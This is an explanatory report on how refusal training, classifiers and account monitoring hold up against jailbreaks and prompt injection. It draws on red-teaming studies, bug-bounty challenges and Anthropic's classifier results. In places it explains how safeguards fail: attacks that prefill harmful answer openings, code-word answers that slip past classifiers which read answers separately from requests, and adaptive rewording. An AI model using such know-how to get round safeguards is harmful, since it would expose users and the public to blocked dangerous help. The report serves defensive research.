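# Can safeguards added after an AI model's release stop jailbreaks that reach the products built on it?

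## What can be changed after a model is released?

A large language model is a program that produces text, including code, in reply to written requests. Training a capable one costs so much that few organisations do it. Most companies that want a model in their software pay for access to someone else's, so a bank's help desk, a coding tool and a homework app may all send their users' questions to the same model. The organisation that trains and releases the model is its developer. A company that puts the model into its own product is a product builder, and whoever uses that product is a downstream user. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls product builders "operators".

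Developers add safeguards to stop their models from helping with serious harm. A safeguard can be any measure with this aim, whether it is inside the model, around it or in the rules for its use. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model so that it gives the blocked help anyway. Cyberattacks are a hard case because much of the relevant skill is dual use, meaning that it serves both defence and attack. Anthropic points out that a company may scan its own code for flaws to fix, and that an attacker can use the same scan as the first step of a break-in.

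Both jailbreaks and repairs of a shared model can reach the products built on it. Where each safeguard is located determines what anyone can repair and how fast.

### The path of a request

Suppose a shop that sells garden tools runs a chat assistant on its website, and a customer asks when to prune roses. The shop's software adds a system prompt to the question. This prompt contains the shop's standing instructions on the assistant's job and manner, and the customer normally never sees it. The software sends the prompt and question together to a data centre where the model runs. In this example the model is hosted, which means it runs on servers controlled by its developer or a cloud partner.

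An input classifier usually checks a request before it reaches the model. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model or detector that flags or blocks harmful requests and answers. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how this works on Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models. If the classifier blocks a request, the product built on the model gets an error code and the customer gets no answer. The standard classifiers cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and an optional detector covers jailbreaks.

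If the classifier lets a question through, such as one about roses, the model starts to answer it. Refusal training takes effect at this stage. It is extra training that changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model declines harmful requests. Any copy of the weights therefore includes the refusal training, but not the classifier, which runs separately on the server.

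The answer then goes through an output classifier. Many products show an answer while the model is still producing it. Azure sends each segment as it is finished and stops when the classifier detects something harmful, so the customer may already have seen the start of a harmful answer. For users who may be breaking its rules, OpenAI may hold back the whole stream until further checks have passed, according to its *Safety checks*. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error entry that the shop's software has to look for.

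Account monitoring is slower and looks at patterns across many requests. It enforces the usage policy, the developer's rules on permitted use, through warnings and bans. On Azure, Microsoft's software looks for recurring signs of abuse, then AI models and sometimes employees review a sample of the flagged traffic. None of those prompts go to OpenAI, so a developer may not see how people use its model through a partner's cloud.

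OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes penalties for suspicious activity that depend on whether a product sends an identifier for each of its users. If the shop sends these identifiers, OpenAI can suspend a single customer; otherwise, the whole shop may temporarily lose access to the model.

### Three meanings of "added after"

People who speak of safeguards "added after" may have quite different moments in mind.

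Some people use "after" to mean after the main training but before release. The main training gives a model its language and knowledge. Refusal training and the classifiers that are ready on launch day are then added. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of staff working on its safeguards in the month before the launch. Laboratory studies of refusal training, most tests of classifiers, and the trials that government institutes run before a launch all concern safeguards of this kind.

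Others mean any change made after release, including routine upkeep. Anthropic expects to adjust its classifiers as it gets feedback and sees how they behave in use, and OpenAI warns product builders that its enforcement criteria may change in the same way. Bans fit this meaning almost by definition, because a model has no users to ban before release. The evidence consists of developers' reports on misuse, their enforcement rules and what happened to accounts.

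The narrowest kind of safeguard added after release is a repair for one reported jailbreak. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it. By the company's figures, the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block the next technique. Measuring that would require tests in which attackers try the system again after the repair.

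### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do something its developer trained it not to do. For example, a reader might find an odd phrasing that gets a model to name the murderer in a detective novel, even though it was trained never to give away the ending. If the phrasing works only for that novel, it is a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests, such as requests for the ending of any detective novel.

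Sources differ somewhat on how broad a range of requests a jailbreak must unblock for the term to apply. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses as its main example an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked on almost any subject, from hacking to sexual content. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* applies the term to a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, and doesn't require it to work on anything else.

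Jailbreaks exist because a model learns from examples which requests are permitted and which are forbidden. CNAS explains that more and better examples make the model more accurate at telling them apart, but no model correctly classifies every request that somebody might invent. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, and aims to keep the successful ones narrow or expensive.

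A jailbreak's severity depends largely on its capability gain, which is how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

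In a prompt injection, the malicious instructions come from material the model is reading, not from its user. Suppose a reader asks an assistant to summarise some reviews of a novel without spoilers, and one of the web pages contains a hidden instruction to name the murderer. If the model follows it, the reader gets the spoiler they wanted to avoid. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a jailbreak by whether the user can be trusted. Refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak because the user is the adversary, but an innocent user whose assistant is attacked by prompt injection still needs the summary, so a defence that abandons the task has also failed.

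*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms differently. It follows a draft standards vocabulary in which a jailbreak is a special case of prompt injection. A success rate for "prompt injection" can therefore refer to either problem, depending on how the publication defines the term.

### What a success rate measures

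Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission, to measure or repair its safeguards. Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks judged successful. A person or another language model may judge success, or the response may be checked against a list of stock refusal phrases. The choice of method can change the result completely.

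Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight kinds of attack on three small models, with 50 harmful requests for each. One kind succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The same kind succeeded in only 4 of 150 (2.7%) when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers then looked at 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 merely put the request back into English.

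Persistence matters as much as the judge. If every try has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each try has a 1% chance of success (*p*), 90 tries succeed at least once about 60% of the time, even though the safeguard doesn't weaken between tries. The International AI Safety Report's November 2025 update put sophisticated attackers' success rate at around half when they had ten attempts. By the formula, that would be roughly 7% per try. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chance per try probably starts lower and rises.

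A model may comply with a harmful request even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues put their 50 requests to Llama 2, an old and small model, in plain words. When they asked each question once, none of the answers counted as a success. When they asked each one 100 times, half of the requests drew at least one answer that the language-model judge counted as harmful. This figure is rough, because some of the output was incoherent and the judge had 100 chances to make a mistake on each request. But a single refusal is clearly weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

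For these reasons, rates from different tests are hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues offer a medical parallel: it would be wrong to call a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Comparing a rate after one try with a rate after 100 is the same mistake.

A safeguard also has to be judged by its false positives, the harmless requests it blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would cut the jailbreak success rate to zero but be useless. Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin, and it made this buffer larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Some jailbreaks therefore get past a filter but obtain nothing dangerous, because the requests they unblock fall within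 the margin.

### Why old attacks flatter a safeguard

The easiest way to test a safeguard is to run a list of known attacks against it, but the people who built the safeguard have often seen the list too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten publicly available classifiers from seven organisations. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest drop, scoring 91.0% on prompts from public test sets and 33.8% on new ones, though other models fell by much less. One possible explanation is that the training data included the public prompts. Maple and colleagues observe that widely publicised styles of attack dominate lists of known attacks, and that an apparent improvement between two tests may reflect only a change in the list.

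Real attackers also react to defences. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and revises the attempt as the defence responds. He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive prompt injection attacks on seven existing defences. On one small model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, while the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. On a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Part of the gap may come from the study's design, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers had drawn from cases where the model was vulnerable. But it is hard to attribute the whole gap to this, because several defences that had looked strong against the fixed attacks did much worse against the adaptive ones, with success rates as high as 50%.

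In their analysis, this happens because the defences learned what known attacks look like. An attacker can get past them by keeping the same aim and changing the wording. A low success rate for old attacks is best treated as a minimum, because a determined attacker will succeed more often.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The discussion so far applies to hosted models. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter. The CTC at West Point, a research centre on terrorism at the US military academy, says that the developer of a closed model can still change it, limit access to it or withdraw it, and can monitor how people use it, whereas a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall them.

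| What might change | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer swaps in retrained weights on the server | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies still work, and their owners can train the refusals away |
| Classifiers | The developer or cloud partner replaces them on the server | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to use any |
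| Usage policy | The host can watch traffic, warn users and close accounts | The developer sees no traffic and has no account to close |
| Access | The host can switch the model off | Nobody can recall the copies |

A developer with central control of a model can switch it off for all its customers at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. But developers sometimes share that control with other companies. When Anthropic brought the model back, it restored it on its own services first and could promise only to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible".

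A product builder that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers becomes the host. It can put classifiers around the model and monitor its customers, which may protect the product's users quite well. But the builder has to install any repairs itself, and an attacker can download the same model and run it without the classifiers. The International AI Safety Report estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. On that estimate, repairing a hosted model can keep a dangerous capability out of reach for less than a year, unless developers of open-weight models find a way to keep that capability out of their own models.

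## Does training a model to refuse stop jailbreaks?

Refusal training stops most people who ask for harmful help in plain words. It also makes jailbreaks fail more often, but it doesn't stop them. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from 2023 to 2025. For each model, at least one known technique worked in 64% of attempts or more.

### Three ways to train refusals

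A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability based on the request and the answer so far. After the main training, these probabilities reflect the text the model learned from, so a request for an email that tricks someone into giving up a password may produce that email. Refusal training adjusts the model's weights until a refusal becomes the more likely reply.

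The simplest method is to show the model examples. Developers collect harmful requests and pair each one with a refusal. They mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Training then makes the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −*α* log *p*(refusal | harmful request) − (1 − *α*) log *p*(helpful answer | harmless request)

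Here *p*(refusal | harmful request) is the probability that the model answers a harmful request with the refusal from the training data. If *p* is 1%, −log *p* is about 4.6; if *p* is 90%, −log *p* is about 0.1. The loss therefore falls as the model gets better at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count compared with the helpful answers.

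Preference training uses two answers to the same harmful request, one safe and one unsafe. In a popular version called direct preference optimisation (DPO), training makes the safe answer more likely than it was in a frozen copy of the starting model, and the unsafe answer less likely. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared DPO with methods that act on a model's internal states, and DPO let the fewest attacks through in most settings.

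In adversarial training, developers collect prompts that jailbroke the model, pair them with refusals and train the model on the pairs. This method is the closest to a repair after release, because a developer can train on each newly reported jailbreak and put the retrained weights on its servers.

### Requests unlike the training examples

No collection of training examples covers everything people might ask. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured the effect of this gap in three small open-weight models that others had already modified to stop refusing. The models gave harmful answers to about 85% of the harmful requests in three public test sets. After ordinary DPO training, they still gave harmful answers to 23.5%.

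The remaining failures were most common for kinds of harm with little training data. For kinds that each made up less than 5% of the training requests, the models still gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the better-covered kinds. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training requests, and the models gave harmful answers in that category 24.2% of the time.

Mislabelled data can make this worse. Kumar and colleagues examined two popular collections of paired answers, using a language model to judge which answers were safe. In one collection, 82.2% of the answers marked as better were harmful, because the label meant only that the other answer was worse. In the other, 87.2% of the answers marked as worse were safe, because the label measured helpfulness. The researchers removed the bad pairs before training, so their 23.5% comes from relatively clean data.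 A developer that used the raw collections would partly train its model to give harmful answers.

They then trained the model on the same examples in a different order. Training began with easy pairs, where the model's own answer already resembled the safe one, and moved on to harder pairs in three stages. This reduced harmful answers from 23.5% to 9.9% overall, and from 24.2% to 3.8% for malware and cyberattacks. Across five kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Better training can fix a good part of the problem without new examples, though about one jailbreak attempt in five still worked.

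### Refusals that depended on the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a more specific weakness that explained why several different jailbreaks worked. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they compared models before and after safety training. The training had mostly changed the first few tokens of the answer. After those tokens, the trained model's probabilities were close to those of the model before safety training.

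A model can look safe even if refusal training has changed only how its answers begin. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first word multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first word. If training reduces the first probability to zero, the product is zero even if the second hasn't changed. The model then refuses reliably as long as its answers open with a refusal, but has little protection if an answer opens in any other way.

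Qi and colleagues tested how the first words of a model's answer affect whether the answer is harmful. A version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, that had received no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with an apology, the figure dropped to 2.1%. When they started a safety-trained model's answers with a few words of a harmful reply, its rate of harmful answers rose from almost zero to more than half.

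They traced the weakness to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start with harmful instructions and then change to a refusal halfway through. Methods that score the model's own answers have a similar gap, because a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever goes on to produce harmful text that can be penalised. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) later added a mathematical explanation. Once a refusal is under way, even a model that hasn't been trained to refuse predicts the following words with some confidence. Training therefore has little to correct there and mostly changes the opening.

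To supply the missing examples, Qi and colleagues built 256 training cases in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They trained Llama 2 on these along with ordinary harmless requests. The success rate of attacks that tampered with the opening of the answer fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. A different attack, which adds computer-generated text to the request, fell only from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests.

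Later work has taken the idea further in several ways:

- Lyu and colleagues found that a model with a well-protected opening could still go wrong later in its answer. Training it to recover from the most dangerous points anywhere in the answer worked better.
- The easy-to-hard training by Kumar and colleagues suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens.
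- *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state increasingly reveals that an answer is harmful as the answer gets longer. Its method inserts a marker partway through the answer and reads the signal there.
- *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation before it replies, which moves the decision out of the first words of the answer.

The 2024 finding therefore describes a common result of the usual training methods, and developers can change those methods. The finding isn't entirely out of date, since *ShallowDefend* still attributes this weakness to current models in general. Qi, Lyu and Kumar and their colleagues all trained models with at most nine billion parameters. Outsiders can't easily check how far the developers of the largest hosted models have adopted such remedies.

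### Ten models against thirteen attacks

In a broader comparison, Xu and colleagues ran 13 published attacks on ten models, using 200 harmful goals from a public test set called HarmBench. They made more than 48,000 attempts, including tests of added defences. Attacks that unfold over a conversation could take up to 20 turns. Two language models judged the answers, and people settled their disagreements.

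| Model | Year | Average success rate | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2024 | 16.8% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 23.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | 35.1% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 41.6% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 56.6% | 96.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61.6% | 99.0% |
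| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 61.8% | 95.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 61.9% | 91.0% |

The review describes the gains in the most resistant models as a "qualitative leap", and the averages support this for a few of them. But newer models weren't always more resistant. Qwen3-235B, from 2025, did no better than Mistral 7B, from 2023. The averages also make every model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can choose the attacks that work best. Someone who tried all 13 attacks would succeed at least as often as the last column shows, and probably more often, since different attacks succeed on different goals.

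Most of the attacks took few tokens and little time. On Llama 3 8B, the average number of tokens used per goal ranged from about 900 to 444,000, and the average time from ten seconds to eleven minutes. The attack that used the most tokens succeeded 97% of the time on that model but failed completely on o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These figures can't show how much refusal training contributed. The review lists extra guardrails for o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the researchers could access these models only through their developers' services. They suggest that the best models benefited from learning to reason about safety rules before answering, extensive red-teaming and several layers of defence, but they didn't test these explanations separately. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so the rates don't describe today's leading systems.

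One of Xu and colleagues' side experiments is more relevant to later repairs. To test whether newer models did well simply because their developers had trained them on HarmBench, they trained two older models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, further on that test set. The average success rate of the 13 attacks fell from about 60% to 32%. On a new set of goals that overlapped little with HarmBench, it fell from about 59% to 33%, which suggests that the models had learned more than a list of forbidden topics.

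However, the size of that second effect is doubtful. The published results for the retrained Mistral on the old goals are identical, for all 13 attacks, to those for the retrained Qwen on the new goals, probably because of a copying mistake. Either way, further training roughly halved the success rate on the old goals, and attackers still succeeded in about a third of their attempts.

### The same attack under different instructions

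Developers usually test a model in its plain form, but product builders add a system prompt. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects refusals in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters against three published attacks. For each attack, they prepared prompts for 50 harmful requests against the plain model, then kept those prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt. The system prompt either gave no personality or described one of five, such as an anxious or a conscientious person. None of the descriptions mentioned safety.

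In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than on the plain model. The largest increase was on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where one attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. No personality was consistently safe or unsafe, and a personality could also make an attack less successful. On Llama 3.1, an agreeable personality cut one attack's success rate from 54% to 2%.

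System prompts that resemble those of real products had similar effects. The researchers took 15 job descriptions, such as English tutor and data analyst, from a public collection and repeated one attack on two Llama 2 models with each description as the system prompt. On the smaller model, all 15 raised the success rate, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. On the larger one, the rate was 14% without a system prompt and ranged from 4% to 64% with one. In these cases the attacker doesn't need to do any extra work, because the product builder has already added the system prompt.

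The headline result did not hold in every test. When the researchers expanded the test to 520 requests from the same collection, the attack's success rate still rose from 1.5% to 53.9%. But on two other collections, the same attack on the same small Llama 2 failed every time, whatever the personality. The researchers judged those tests more crudely, by looking for refusal phrases, so the comparison isn't exact. The attack's results also varied less between personalities when the researchers let the model choose its words more randomly, as many products do. Several of the other models were already so weak against this attack, with success rates above 80% in every state, that a system prompt could hardly make them more vulnerable.

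All seven models are small and fairly old, and the study didn't cover long conversations or tool use. It still gives good reason to doubt that one test of a plain model describes every product built on it. Cyberattacks are an additional concern because 162 of the 520 requests were about malicious software, and only 12% of those failed under every system prompt. For terrorist content, 67% did, though there were only 12 such requests.

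### What more training costs

The two terms of the loss pull against each other whenever harmful and harmless requests look alike. A model that sees many jailbreaks in training may learn to refuse anything written in the style of a jailbreak. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this in two models that had extra training on jailbreak prompts alone:

| | 8-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
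|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 11.5% → 2–3% | 20.1% → about 1% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | 20–22% → 74–84% | 14–22% → 90–94% |
| Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts | 4.5% → 32–36% | 5.1% → 44–55% |

For the larger model, the training prevented about nine successes in every 100 jailbreak attempts but caused about 30 more refusals in every 100 ordinary requests. Nearly everyone who uses a homework app or a help desk asks for something harmless, so few product builders could accept that tradeoff. The researchers attribute the refusals to the jailbreak examples, because fine-tuning itself didn't cause them.

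Training a model to refuse doesn't always have such large side effects. Kumar and colleagues reported almost no false positives after their easy-to-hard training, and scores on two general ability tests changed by about three percentage points at most. However, their false-positive test used harmless questions that sound dangerous. It didn't include harmless prompts in the style of a jailbreak, where *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* found the most refusals, so a model might do well on one kind of prompt and badly on the other.

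The loss of ability is usually smaller. After Qi and colleagues' extra training, Llama 2's answers beat those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. Xu and colleagues tested a fine-tuning method called CircuitBreaker, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal states when they lead towards harmful output. It slightly reduced accuracy on tasks such as mathematics and logic. Averaged over the 13 attacks, it prevented roughly three-quarters of the jailbreaks that had worked on two models, but the share ranged from 23% to 100% across individual attacks.

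### The case for keeping it

Most people who ask for something harmful never try a jailbreak, and refusal training works best against them. When Park and colleagues put their harmful requests to the seven models in plain words, none succeeded under any of the six system prompts. Kumar and colleagues found that even ordinary DPO prevented most harmful answers to direct requests. Repeating a plain request weakens this protection, as Nguyen and colleagues found with Llama 2. But someone who has to ask many times or find a working jailbreak leaves more activity for account monitoring to detect.

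Refusal training also takes few computing resources to run. A developer trains the model once, and the model then refuses without a second program reading each request. In Xu and colleagues' measurements, CircuitBreaker used no extra tokens or memory and added about 0.2 seconds per answer, while a defence that rewrote finished answers added about 30 seconds. Because the training is part of the model's weights, it still works when a classifier is down, as can happen on Azure.

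The effect of this training can wear off, however, if a customer fine-tunes the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that fine-tuning on even harmless data removed the safety behaviour its training had instilled. Adaptive attacks may also succeed more often than these fixed comparisons suggest.

Xu and colleagues recommend combining refusal training with filters that check requests while the model is in use. They tested each added defence on its own, so their results don't show how many jailbreaks would get past both. If each let through 20% of attempts and they failed independently, 4% would get past both. But a jailbreak that gets past one may well get past the other, so the combined rate could be as high as 20%.

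## How much protection do classifiers add?

Classifiers stop most of the known jailbreaks that refusal training lets through. In one test by Anthropic, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They are less reliable against people who study them and keep trying. Some of these people have got through after a few dozen hours of work.

Most of the detailed evidence is about Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company introduced in 2025 and redesigned in 2026. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and they mainly covered requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The results may not apply to cyberattacks, where harmful requests look much more like ordinary work.

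### How Anthropic builds a classifier

The "constitution" is a set of written rules listing which content to allow and which to block. For example, according to Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The rules on allowed content keep the classifier from blocking too much, as harmless examples do in refusal training.

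In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned the rules into training data using a language model that had not been trained to refuse requests. The model wrote requests for every category on both lists, then answered them. The researchers made more examples by translating and rewording these, and by putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and added a large pool of ordinary harmless requests.

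If a new danger appears, a developer can change the rules and generate fresh examples without waiting for real ones. The developer can also add a new classifier after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

The 2025 design had two classifiers, both of them language models with extra training. One read the request. The other read the answer as the main model produced it and estimated, after every token, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. The system stopped the answer as soon as one estimate was too high:

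stop at token *t* if max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ) > threshold

With a threshold of 50%, estimates of 3%, 10% and 62% would end the answer at the third token.

### Two early systems

Anthropic's first results come from two systems. The earlier one was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions, and paid out $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic says "over 3,000 hours".

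Nobody found a universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 reports contained successful answers to all ten questions, and nine contained successful answers to more than six. When the answers had to match the unprotected model's detail, no report contained successful answers to more than five questions. Some of these successes were probably of little use to an attacker, because long answers scored well if they happened to mention the right topics.

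However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical.

The second system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It used smaller classifiers and many more harmless examples, and it covered only chemical weapons. The researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. They had discarded prompts that failed even on a model without refusal training, which helps explain the 86% rate without classifiers. The test included techniques kept out of the training data, so the classifiers weren't just recognising old examples. But the list of prompts was fixed, and nobody revised the ones that failed.

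This system was practical to use. It needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone, and it led to 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of the prompts that people had written to attack the prototype:

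| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers provided nearly all the protection here. Even the unprotected model's answers revealed little, probably because participants had disguised their questions so heavily that the answers no longer contained what they wanted.

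A filter that sometimes fails can still stop someone who needs many correct answers. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from other sources. It also doesn't apply where one answer is enough to do damage.

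### The 2025 public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had the classifiers. The challenge lasted a week and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions. It paid the four winners $55,000.

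The company counted as serious the 339 participants who passed at least one level. Together they held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Finding a universal jailbreak therefore took a lot of work, but a motivated group could easily do that much.

Some conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found. But real attackers don't have to stop after seven days and have no reason to report a success.

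### Checking the request and the answer together

The 2025 design checked requests and answers separately, and further testing showed that attackers could exploit this. An answer in code words can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't read the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the request. It was harder to beat but needed 50% more computing than the old pair.

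Anthropic offset the extra computation by checking in two stages. A classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so the developer can make the first stage very sensitive without annoying many users.

In the final version, the first stage isn't a separate language model at all. As a model produces each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text so far. A linear probe is a small detector that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

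*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Here the *a* values are activations, the *w* values are weights, and *b* is a constant. A high *z* suggests harmful content. A single odd token can cause a misleading spike, so the system averages *z* over neighbouring tokens.

The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations that the main model computes anyway. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model, on which a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

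If the probe's score is high enough, the stronger classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the two detectors helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the combination let fewer attacks through than either detector alone. The researchers tuned the weights for this comparison on the same exchanges, which overstates the benefit a little, but equal weights worked almost as well.

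### Results of the 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four designs in turn. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got useful answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
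| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and about a twenty-ninth as much as the older pair. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

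The refusal rate also fell, though by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. The final system flagged 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month-long shadow deployment that began in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system normally records its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic gets 87% by comparing this rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic in the newer measurements, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one.

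It is harder to tell how much safer the final system is. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on it over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to develop. At the 2025 design's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 such jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Together, the three newer designs allowed 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. The evidence for reading the whole exchange is therefore stronger than the evidence for the last round of changes. Even this comparison is rough, because the rewards, some of the questions and the models behind the classifiers changed between rounds.

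Three of the four designs also failed completely at least once. On the older design, four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work as reported by the participants. One jailbreak did so on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme managed it on the two-stage design, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with automated tools and a great deal of effort.

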